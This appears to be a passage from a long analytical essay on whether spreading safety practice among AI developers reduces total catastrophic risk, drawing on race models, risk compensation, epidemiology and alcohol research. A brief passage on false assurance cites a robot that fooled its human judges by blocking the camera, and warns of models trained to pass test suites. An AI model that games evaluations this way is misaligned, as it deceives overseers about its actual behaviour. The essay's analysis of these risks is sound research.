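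A small side effect of this kind could outweigh a large improvement. In the five-developer example, halving the risk at A, B, C and D lowered the total from 5.85% to 5.43%. If their efforts also raised E's risk from 5% to just over 5.4%, the gain would disappear.

### Careful developers may fall behind

The competition argument has four premises. Developers with better AI improve faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research. Developers with stricter safety standards advance more slowly. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe. And without regulation, careful developers adopt more new safeguards than reckless ones do. If all this is true, each new safeguard slows careful developers more than reckless ones, and a reckless developer eventually takes the lead. People who make this argument usually want more effort to go into laws that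 bind all developers.

The weakest premise is that safety work slows a developer down. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* calls this effect a safety tax, meaning that whatever a developer spends on safety it can't spend on performance. Some safety work clearly does slow development. Tests take staff time and computing power, and engineers may have to retrain a model that fails. Z.ai and Anthropic both accepted short delays for safety.

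Other safety work earns back its cost. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that the same technique often makes a system both safer and more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests. A more useful model earns more money, which its developer can spend on training the next one. Guest and colleagues count this as a danger in its own right, since safety work might then speed up dangerous capabilities more than it improves safeguards. This is the opposite of the danger in the competition argument, because here safety work helps the careful developer move faster.

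The industry's record so far doesn't suggest a large safety tax, since Anthropic, the company with the best safety grades, also had the strongest public model. This is weak evidence, because a company with enough money and talent can lead despite a large tax. The tax could also grow if stronger models need safeguards that take months to build.

If leaders improve faster, that also helps a careful company that is ahead keep its lead. The argument therefore holds only if the safety tax is large enough to outweigh the advantages of leading, and nobody has measured that tax.

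One response is to subsidise the careful companies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) warns that such subsidies don't reliably promote safety unless the favoured companies are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

### What the race models assume

Many mathematical models of this kind of race build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions directly reduces a team's chances of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

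A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting precautions slightly raises that chance, and the price is a greater risk of disaster if the team does win. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to pay that price. In equilibrium:

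Chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the chance of disaster is zero. A large μ makes the race safer because differences in capability then matter more than anything a team can gain by neglecting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives example results from their formulas, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

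| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals or information raises the risk at these settings but lowers it at some others. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. With five teams that have no information, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

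The case where every team's capability is public gives the competition argument some support. The most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader that loses ground reduces its precautions to stay in front. If e is 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%.

However, the model assumes that the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax both assumptions. They add luck, so a small advantage makes winning more likely but not certain. If luck matters enough, cutting corners helps a team too little to justify the danger, and the race is perfectly safe. Publishing everyone's capabilities then does no harm. It becomes the most dangerous policy only when a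 team with a small lead nearly always wins.

For the least careful developers, the more important assumption is whether a developer that loses the race can still cause a disaster. If only the winner can, a reckless developer that stays behind is harmless. That might be true of a race to a single decisive weapon, but open-weight models can do harm from several months behind the frontier. When losers can also cause disasters, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that weaker teams take more care, since their choices now matter even if they lose. But every team also has a reason to take less care, because a rival may cause a disaster however cautious the team is. This second effect is stronger, so total risk rises. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments should in that case concentrate on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. That advice may not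 suit an industry where some developers care much less about disaster than others.

In other models, restraint can spread. UChicago Harris (2026) describes one by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. But if one firm commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down as well, provided they believe the commitment, and all of them can end up better off. In this model, a careful developer's slowdown lowers the risk at the others, whereas under the competition argument it raises that risk.

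*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that progress in safety research can itself make restraint more attractive. Its two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, g, as a fraction of their top speed. Going above the threshold exposes both to a disaster. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying on the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the danger above the threshold is a constant rate, λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

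- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, and they race.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not.
- Between the cutoffs, either can happen.

When α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3, the outcome depends on how fast safety advances. At half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race because λ is below both. At nine-tenths of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes stable because λ is above both. The cutoffs fall because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for safety when safety improves faster.

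This result depends on safety progress that both firms share and on a disaster that ruins both. A developer that ignores the danger would race regardless of the threshold. Secrecy also weakens the result, because a firm that can hide its internal models for long enough can build a lasting lead before the other finds out. This makes pacing harder to sustain at moderate levels of danger.

### A race in the laboratory

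People may not behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more each round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units of money, or half of that in a tie.

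A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The experiment supported neither of the two hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate test didn't predict their choices. The findings in the paper's title and abstract come from analyses that the researchers added afterwards.

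The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that players chose Unsafe more often when they fell behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also did not appear among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent.

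If players copy a rival's carelessness, they may also copy a rival's care. The experiment therefore gives some support to the hope that good safety practice spreads between developers, as well as to the worry that racing erodes it. It doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's, since each choice depended on the whole history of the game. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people other than the developers.

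### Safer technology and riskier use

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risk smaller. The best-known claim about it comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset almost the whole benefit of legally required safety devices, such as seat belts, partly by driving less carefully. Engineering studies from the early 1970s had implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices. Some of Peltzman's data suggested that the devices had reduced deaths among people in cars but increased deaths among pedestrians, whom they didn't protect.

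Later evidence on seat belts was mostly more favorable. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws, and reported in 2003 that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless. But Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied a more competitive setting, and reported in 2007 that professional stock-car drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. An AI company trying to overtake a rival may respond to safety improvements more like a racing driver than an ordinary motorist.

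*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how competition could completely reverse a safety gain. In its model, two rival states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each stage, a state can deploy the strongest version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The strongest version is the most likely to win the contest and also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

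In one example, one state starts ahead, enmity is fairly low, and the weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the strongest version's risk is above about 20%, both states can hold back, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up before either has mastered the technology. If the risk is below about 17%, they deploy the strongest version at every stage. With the draft's settings, lowering the strongest version's risk from 22% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

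Once both states are using the strongest version, further safety improvements reduce the total risk. More hostile states reach that point sooner because they are willing to deploy even a very dangerous version. Safety improvements are therefore more likely to raise the total risk when the rivals are less hostile and so more cautious.

The same thing can happen in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Suppose safety still advances at nine-tenths of top speed, but the danger above the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.05. That is below the lower cutoff, so two firms that had been pacing themselves in complete safety would start to race and face real danger.

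Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model that Trager and Stafford also worked on. In that model too, competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because firms use the breakthrough to build more powerful systems at the same level of risk. But Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would raise total risk, because that would require some restrictive assumptions. The results probably differ partly because the states in Stafford's model have only a few options, so a small safety improvement can move them to a much riskier one. By contrast, a firm that can adjust its risk gradually may lose only part of the gain.

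Firms that care little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as they can afford. If so, they can't offset a safety improvement by taking more risk, so in this model any improvement they adopt makes them safer. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a problem at developers that still limit performance for the sake of safety, and these developers are also the most likely to adopt new safety methods.

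A developer's customers can also offset its safety improvements by doing less themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, each of which can add its own safety training. If a business wants 100 units of protection and the supplier provides 60, the business adds 40. If the supplier instead provides 80, the business adds only 20 and is no safer than before. In this model, total protection never falls, and it rises once the supplier provides more than the business wanted.

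Competition among those businesses generally pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants lower accident costs than its rivals. The supplier may spend too little, because its customers don't pay it for the full benefit of its safety spending. This looks more hopeful than the race models, but Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the businesses money and that extra safety doesn't make a model less useful. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition seems to encourage safety when a failure hurts the company's own profits, and to discourage it when being first is worth more to the company than avoiding harm to others.

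### Safe enough for the developer

A company may hold back a dangerous system because a disaster would ruin the company. Some safety work can then reduce the risk enough to make release worthwhile for the company, but not for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley.

Suppose a company would earn $2 billion by releasing a model, and its users would gain another $3 billion. A catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than the $10 billion it owns. The company gains from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, because 20% of $10 billion is $2 billion. Society as a whole gains only if the chance is below 0.5%, because 0.5% of $1 trillion is $5 billion.

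| Chance of catastrophe if released | Company's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$1 billion | No | 0 |
| 10% | +$1 billion | Yes | −$95 billion |
| 1% | +$1.9 billion | Yes | −$5 billion |
| 0.1% | +$1.99 billion | Yes | +$4 billion |

In the valley, where the chance of catastrophe is between 0.5% and 20%, the company releases the model even though society would be better off without it. Safety work that lowers the chance from 30% to 10% leaves society $95 billion worse off on average, because it leads the company to release. Every further improvement then helps, but society remains worse off than without the release until the chance falls below 0.5%.

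A company that bore more of the loss would be more cautious. If compulsory insurance or a similar rule made it liable for $400 billion, it would release the model only if the risk were below 0.5%, and the valley would disappear. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block a release that benefits only the developer. They also recommend reducing the number of actors who can release a dangerous system on their own, for instance by protecting model weights from theft.

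Better safeguards can raise risk by making release more likely, but only if the developer would otherwise have withheld the system. This applies to companies whose policies tie release to safety. Under DeepSeek's new policy, for example, better safeguards could make it possible to publish the weights of a frontier model, so the public depends on DeepSeek to set its red lines in the right place. Z.ai, by contrast, released GLM-5.2 even though the model refused no risky tasks, so adding some refusals could hardly have made release more likely and would have made it a little safer.

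### Mistaking a good record for safety

A developer can also enter the valley by accident, if it believes its system is safer than it is. Guest and colleagues describe several ways safety work could create this false assurance. A system may only appear to have learned what its developers wanted. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Methods that control today's models may fail on stronger ones, after governments have seen them work early on and concluded that the problem is under control. Some companies may also do safety work mainly for show.

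Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that organisations can drift into danger while following every safety procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after a seal failed. Engineers had seen seal damage on earlier flights. After each safe return, NASA's managers found the damage easier to accept, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

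The managers' inference was weak. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe has even less evidence, and its next model will be more capable than the earlier ones.

Barkett and colleagues see the same pressures in AI. Companies are in a hurry, concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases, and developers largely assess themselves, much as Boeing's employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. They concede that the evidence is consistent with normalization but doesn't prove it, since companies also revise their policies as they learn. To tell normalization from learning, they suggest checking whether the changes follow what competitors do or new information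 about safety. Many safety frameworks have clauses about competitors, which is an uncomfortable sign of normalization. On the other hand, AI companies employ people whose job is to worry about such failures, and they discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

The spread of safety practices can also spread false assurance. If nine developers adopt the same tests and the tests miss a danger, all nine may release systems with the same flaw and cite one another's results as reassurance. This is worse than having no tests only if the developers would otherwise have been more careful. A developer that was going to release its model anyway loses nothing by running an imperfect test, and may find a fault. The risk is greater where passing the tests replaces another precaution, such as a slow release to a few customers or an examination by outsiders. Preventing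 small accidents may also make people less cautious, since it removes some of the warnings.

### Which techniques are most exposed

Safety techniques are most likely to increase risk when they make a system more attractive to release without fixing its worst failures. Training that makes an agent more reliable at everyday work is a likely example. It improves the product, brings in money for the next model, and encourages customers to give the agent wider permissions, but rare and serious failures may remain. Misuse filters can increase risk when they are the last thing a developer needs before releasing a very capable model, particularly if attackers can get around them more easily than the developer thinks. Standard test suites can make a model seem safer than it is, especially if developers train their models to pass them.

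Among safety measures, a long pause by a single company is the most likely to let competitors catch up. Short delays and routine tests are much less likely to do so, because they take little time compared with the months by which the leading companies are ahead of most of their followers.

Better security for model weights is less likely to raise risk in this way. It takes money and slows researchers down, but it doesn't make a model more tempting to release, and it leaves fewer people able to misuse it. Repairs to widely used software protect people from every developer's models. They could make companies somewhat bolder about releasing models that are good at hacking, but the repaired flaws stay repaired whatever those companies do. Demonstrations of how AI systems fail, including small models deliberately trained to misbehave, are probably the least likely to raise risk in this way, because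 they make the danger look larger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger favours pacing over racing.

How likely a safety technique is to raise risk also depends on who adopts it. With a filter, a careful company might release a model it would otherwise have kept back. If a company had already released a similar model without a filter, adding the same one would almost certainly reduce the risk.

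## How the shape of the carefulness distribution changes the answer

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that doctors can often prevent more disease by slightly lowering everyone's risk than by treating the people at highest risk, even though most people would have stayed healthy anyway. Raising average practice could likewise do more good than reforming the worst AI developer if developers resemble Rose's patients, but Rose assumed that when a population's average improves, its extremes improve too.

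### Rose's population strategy

Rose's argument begins with the fact that a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In figures he used, women aged 40 or over were at least 18 times as likely as women under 30 to have a baby with Down's syndrome. But they had only 1% of all babies, and 13% of the babies with the condition. Women under 30 had 78% of all babies and 51% of those with the condition.

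A high-risk strategy finds the most exposed people and treats them. A population strategy tries to shift the whole distribution, for example by getting everyone to eat less salt. Rose calculated that lowering everybody's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would prevent about 30% of the deaths that blood pressure causes. This is an example of the prevention paradox, in which a measure greatly benefits a population but does very little for each person in it.

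People find this reasoning hard to apply. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's ideas, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway and asked why anyone bothered with such drivers instead of boy racers. Slightly fast drivers may cause more deaths in total than boy racers if there are enough of them. Likewise, whether the most careless AI developer, the seemingly obvious target, is the best one depends on how many developers there are and how much risk each poses.

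Group sizes are less favourable to a population strategy in AI. Women under 30 had 78 times as many babies as women of 40 or over, whereas moderately careful AI developers might outnumber careless ones by nine to one. Nine moderately careful developers together carry more risk than one careless developer only if each carries, on average, more than a ninth of the careless developer's risk.

### Whether extremes follow averages

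Rose compared 52 centres in 32 countries and found that where the average for a cardiovascular risk factor was higher, more people also had extreme values (described in Penman and Johnson, 2006, *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*). He thought the spread around the average stayed roughly constant as the average moved, though he suspected severe obesity was an exception.

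Body mass index (BMI), or weight adjusted for height, seems to be an exception to the rule. In *The Idea of Uniform Change*, Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian (2016) found considerable evidence that BMI distributions have widened over time. They concluded that averages alone can misrepresent how a population is changing, which affects the balance between universal and targeted measures.

An earlier analysis, *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* (Razak and Corsi, 2013), measured the widening using surveys of more than 730,000 women in 37 low- and middle-income countries. For each one-point rise in the median, the 95th percentile rose by about 1.6 points and the 5th percentile by only 0.6. If carelessness followed the same pattern when it fell, the most careless developers would improve more than the average. However, average weight rose in most of these countries, so the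 data are a poor guide to what happens when an average falls.

Another difficulty is that the average includes the extremes. *Correlation between mean body mass index in the population* reports that in 26 Brazilian state capitals, average BMI was positively correlated with the obesity rate. With obese people left out of the average, the correlation was weak or absent, except for a moderate one among women. An average safety grade for AI developers likewise rises when the worst developer improves, even if the others did not influence that developer. A fair test of spillover would compare the worst developer with the average of the others.

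Epidemiologists also disagree about who benefits from population-wide measures. Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin argued in 2008 that such measures can widen health inequalities, because people who are already better off tend to benefit first. Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that this depends on the measure. A campaign for healthy eating requires each person to act, and people with little time or money may do the least. Reducing the salt in factory-made bread also reaches people who ignored the campaign. *Sick individuals and sick populations*, a retrospective published twenty years after Rose's paper, supports the population approach, arguing that changes in norms have benefited the most deprived, whereas individual approaches have protected them less.

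Careful developers are the most likely to follow a published guide to safety testing. A safeguard that is switched on by default in widely used training software could reach developers that would never have sought it out, although a determined developer could switch it off.

### Heavy drinkers and average drinkers

Alcohol researchers have debated the same assumption since the 1950s, when Sully Ledermann noticed that deaths from liver cirrhosis were correlated with a population's average drinking. This puzzled him, because ordinary drinkers don't die of cirrhosis. As Raninen and Livingston (2020) recount in *The theory of collectivity of drinking cultures*, Ole-Jørgen Skog proposed an explanation in 1985. People adjust their drinking to that of their friends, who adjust to their own friends, so a change can spread through a whole society. Skog expected light and heavy drinkers to "move in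 concert up and down the consumption scale".

Oldham, Callinan and colleagues (2019), in *The decline in youth drinking in England*, distinguish three possible patterns of change in drinking. Under hard collectivity, all drinkers change in the same direction and by the same proportion. Under soft collectivity, they change by different proportions, and some may not change at all, but none move in the opposite direction. Under polarisation, some drink more while others drink less.

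Researchers studying drinking have found examples of each pattern. *The collectivity of changes in alcohol consumption revisited* (2014) followed three countries over 30 to 40 years. *Changes in self-reported alcohol consumption at high and low consumption* (Tran, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Lithuanian drinkers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The percentages below come from the averages these studies report.

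| Population | Change in average drinking | Change among the heaviest drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the United States, Finland and Norway (*The collectivity of changes in alcohol consumption revisited*) | Down in the United States, up in Finland and Norway | Same direction, by about the same proportion |
| English drinkers aged 11 to 15, 2001 to 2016 (Oldham and colleagues) | −66% | −44% at the 95th percentile |
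| Lithuanian adult drinkers, 2015 to 2020 (Tran and colleagues) | −7% | +34% in the top tenth |

Lithuania is the clearest case of the average improving while the tail got worse. Consumption fell by about a fifth among the bottom nine-tenths of drinkers, but it rose enough in the top tenth to cancel most of that drop in the average. The result is somewhat uncertain because fewer than four in ten of the people approached took part, and the two surveys covered different people.

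*The collectivity of British alcohol consumption trends across different temporal processes* (Holmes, Ally and colleagues, 2019) reports that drinking per person in Britain had fallen by 18% since 2004, while the rate of deaths caused by alcohol had risen by 6%. Polarisation may help explain this. In one of the trends the paper found among women, lighter drinkers cut their consumption by 18%, while consumption rose by 11% at the median and by 28% at the 99th percentile. Another possible explanation is that heavy-drinking generations had reached the ages at which alcohol does the most damage.

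A shock can also affect the tail for longer than the average. Buss, Oldham and colleagues (2025), in *Has alcohol consumption in England returned to pre‐COVID‐19 pandemic levels?*, found that average drinking jumped in April 2020 and then gradually fell back towards its old level. The share of adults drinking at levels that suggest dependence rose from 0.9% to 1.7%, and had not clearly begun to fall by the end of 2024. A switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews probably exaggerated both jumps.

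Researchers can't yet predict reliably when the extremes will follow the average. Rossow, Bye and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Alcohol Consumption during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, suggest that drinkers' consumption rises or falls together when they all respond to the same change, whereas the pandemic affected groups differently. Skog expected exceptions to his theory where people have little influence on one another or groups drink in very different ways. Holmes and colleagues found that none of these exceptions convincingly fitted Britain.

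By these standards, it is doubtful that AI developers would move together. The leading American companies compete for the same engineers and customers, so they have good reason to watch one another. But Mistral and DeepSeek work under different governments and earn their money differently. A law or customer requirement covering all these companies is more like a common stimulus than a research paper is, because each company can ignore a paper.

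### Four invented distributions

How much a better average helps also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the examples below, each developer has a carelessness score, and those above a fixed score count as dangerous. All the figures are invented.

| Illustration | What changes | Dangerous share before | Dangerous share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bell curve | Everyone improves by half a standard deviation | 0.135% | 0.023% |
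| 2. Widening bell curve | The average improves by the same amount, but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2 | 0.135% | 0.177% |
| 3. Long tail | Everyone's carelessness falls by a fifth | 1% | 0.72% |
| 4. Two clusters | Only the careful cluster improves | 10% | 10% |

The bell curve is a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the dangerous level is 3. If m is the average and σ the standard deviation:

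Dangerous share = 1 − Φ((3 − m)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Moving the average from 0 to −0.5 puts the dangerous level 3.5 standard deviations away instead of 3. That reduces the dangerous share by 83%, because a normal curve thins out very quickly at its ends. Rose's strategy works best in this setting.

The widening bell curve's average improves by the same amount, but the dangerous level is only 3.5/1.2, or about 2.9, standard deviations from the average, so the dangerous share rises by 31%. If the standard deviation grows by more than about 17%, to above 1.17, the dangerous share rises despite the better average. In Lithuania, the standard deviation of drinking grew by 47%.

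The long tail follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5, so the share of developers above any level of carelessness x is proportional to 1/x^1.5. The share above twice any level is therefore 35% of the share above that level. If everyone becomes 20% less careless, the share above the dangerous level falls to 0.8^1.5, or 72%, of its old value. To match the 83% reduction on the bell curve, everyone would have to become 69% less careless.

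In the two-cluster case, 80% of developers are centred on a carelessness of 0 and 20% on 3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half the careless cluster, or 10% of all developers, is above the dangerous level of 3. If the careful cluster improves by half a point, average carelessness falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the dangerous share hardly changes. If the careless cluster improves by half a point instead, the average falls only to 0.5, but the dangerous share falls from 10% to 3.2%.

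With so few AI developers, the chance that at least one is dangerous is a more useful measure. If 15 developers were independent draws from the original bell curve, that chance would be about 2%. Shifting the curve would lower it to 0.35%, but it would return to 2% if the number of developers grew to 87, even if every newcomer came from the improved distribution. Average practice therefore has to keep improving as more companies become able to build dangerous systems, or the risk will rise again.

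### Which developers have to move

The risk-share rule includes the risk from developers below the dangerous level, which a count of dangerous developers leaves out. The next table applies the rule to ten hypothetical developers and shows how much total risk falls if a group of them halves its own risk.

| Shape | Risks of the ten developers, in arbitrary units | All move | Only the middle moves | Only the most careful move | Only the most careless move |
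|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bell | Two at 4, six at 5, two at 6 | 50% | 30% | 8% | 12% |
| Long tail | Two at 1, six at 2, one at 6, one at 30 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 36% |
| Two clusters | Five at 1, five at 9 | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% |

If every developer halves their risk, total risk halves whatever the shape of the distribution, so in this table the shape matters only when some developers don't respond. The bell curve and the long tail gave different results earlier because the same reduction in carelessness reduced the number of dangerous developers by a different proportion in each.

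The column for the middle shows that better practice at mid-tier developers could remove nearly a third of the risk if the distribution is a narrow bell, but an industry with two clusters has no mid-tier developers to improve. The column for the most careful developers shows the case the pessimists describe, where better practice removes little of the risk whatever the distribution's shape.

The same rule gives the amount of spillover to the least careful developers that is needed for diffusion to matter. Suppose diffusion matters if it lowers total risk by 10%, and adopters cut their own risk by 20%.

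| Non-adopters' share of total risk | Fall in total risk without spillover | Spillover (fall in non-adopters' risk) needed for a 10% fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | None |
| 70% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 2% | 8.9% |

Even when non-adopters hold 90% of the risk, they need to improve less than half as much as the adopters. In percentage terms, consumption among the heaviest young drinkers in England fell about two-thirds as much as the average. If careless developers improved two-thirds as much as careful ones, the risk they pose would fall by about 13% and total risk by about 14%.

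If non-adopters hold 90% of the risk, a 2.2% increase in their risk would cancel the adopters' entire reduction in risk. When risk is this concentrated, the total depends far more on how the least careful developers respond than on how many careful developers adopt a practice.

### What is known about the AI distribution

Nobody has measured how carefulness is distributed across all the developers able to build dangerous systems. The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers nine companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13, but it measures how open they are about their models. Together the two cover 14 companies, and neither includes Moonshot AI, which makes the leading open-weight model.

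Companies are also becoming less willing to help with such measurements. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a transparency report in 2025, down from 74% a year earlier.

The safety grades have sometimes looked like two clusters. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between 2.08 and 2.67 points, and the other five companies between 0.98 and 1.17. By July 2026 the lower group had spread out, with Meta at 1.32 and DeepSeek at 0.47. Across the same eight companies, the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39 and the standard deviation rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

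The average seems to be worsening and the spread widening, but the scores vary too much between editions to establish a trend, as DeepSeek's swings show. The apparent decline also depends on the starting date, since the seven companies graded in both July 2025 and July 2026 had a slightly higher average in 2026.

Grades also aren't probabilities, so a company with half the points of another isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. If each point lost doubled a company's risk, the three companies that the Future of Life Institute failed in July 2026 would account for 51% of the nine companies' combined risk. If each point lost multiplied risk by ten, they would account for 76%. Improving the other six companies would help a good deal in the first case and much less in the second, and the grades are consistent with both.

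Both calculations treat the nine companies as equally capable, which they aren't. If careless developers tend to be behind the frontier, as DeepSeek is, their weaker models partly offset the risk from their carelessness.

That protection is temporary. In the five-developer example, A to D had a combined yearly risk of 0.9%, against 5% for E. If A to D reach a dangerous level of capability in January and E reaches it in May, A to D account for all the risk until May, and halving their risk halves the total. Once E catches up, the same improvement lowers the total by only about 8%, and the reduction over the whole year is about 11%. The careful developers' own precautions therefore make the most difference soon after a dangerous ability appears. Methods they publish in those months could still reach E before it catches up.

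These measurements leave out many small actors. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing requests has, in effect, become a developer with no safety practice. There could be thousands of these people, and raising the average among companies doesn't change how they behave. What they can do depends largely on the weights that a few larger developers publish, so one of those developers could reduce the risk from many small actors by withholding a dangerous model.

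### Moving one extreme developer or moving the average

The value of reforming one extreme developer depends on its risk share, s. For the other developers to reduce total risk by as much as it can, they need this cut in their own risk:

Cut needed from the others = cut at the extreme developer × s/(1 − s)

Suppose the most careless of the ten developers could cut its risk by 10%. In the narrow bell, it accounts for 12% of the total risk, and the other nine could lower the total by the same amount by cutting their own risk by 1.4%. In the long tail, it accounts for 60%, and the other nine would need to cut theirs by 15%. If it accounted for 90%, they would need to cut theirs by 90%.

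The least careful developer may also be the hardest to influence. In the long-tail example, suppose that free tools and training would certainly get the other nine developers to cut their risk by 20%, which would lower total risk by 8%. A campaign that got the least careful developer to halve its risk would lower the total by 30%, but it might fail. On average, the campaign is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 27%. If that developer held 90% of the total risk, a 5% chance of success would be enough.

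From 1919 to 1955, Sweden rationed alcohol, mainly to control problem drinkers. When rationing ended, the number of heavy drinkers rose dramatically but total consumption changed little, according to Rossow and colleagues. Rationing had apparently limited the heaviest drinking without much effect on the average. A binding limit on the most dangerous AI releases might likewise reduce catastrophic risk without much changing most companies' practice or the industry's average safety grade.

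Such a limit works only if the authorities can tell whom or what to restrict. Rose found it difficult to predict who would fall ill, even with medical tests. In a British study, the 2% of men who had both risk factors and early signs of heart disease had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years, but they accounted for only 12% of all heart attacks.

Mistral came last in the July 2026 grades, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the largest share of catastrophic risk. A more capable developer that no index covers could account for more, so a government that chose its target by those grades might start with the wrong company. Gleave's idea of requiring every model above a fixed capability level to be safe would avoid the need to pick a company in advance. To enforce it, the government would still need to test models from developers that the present indexes leave out.
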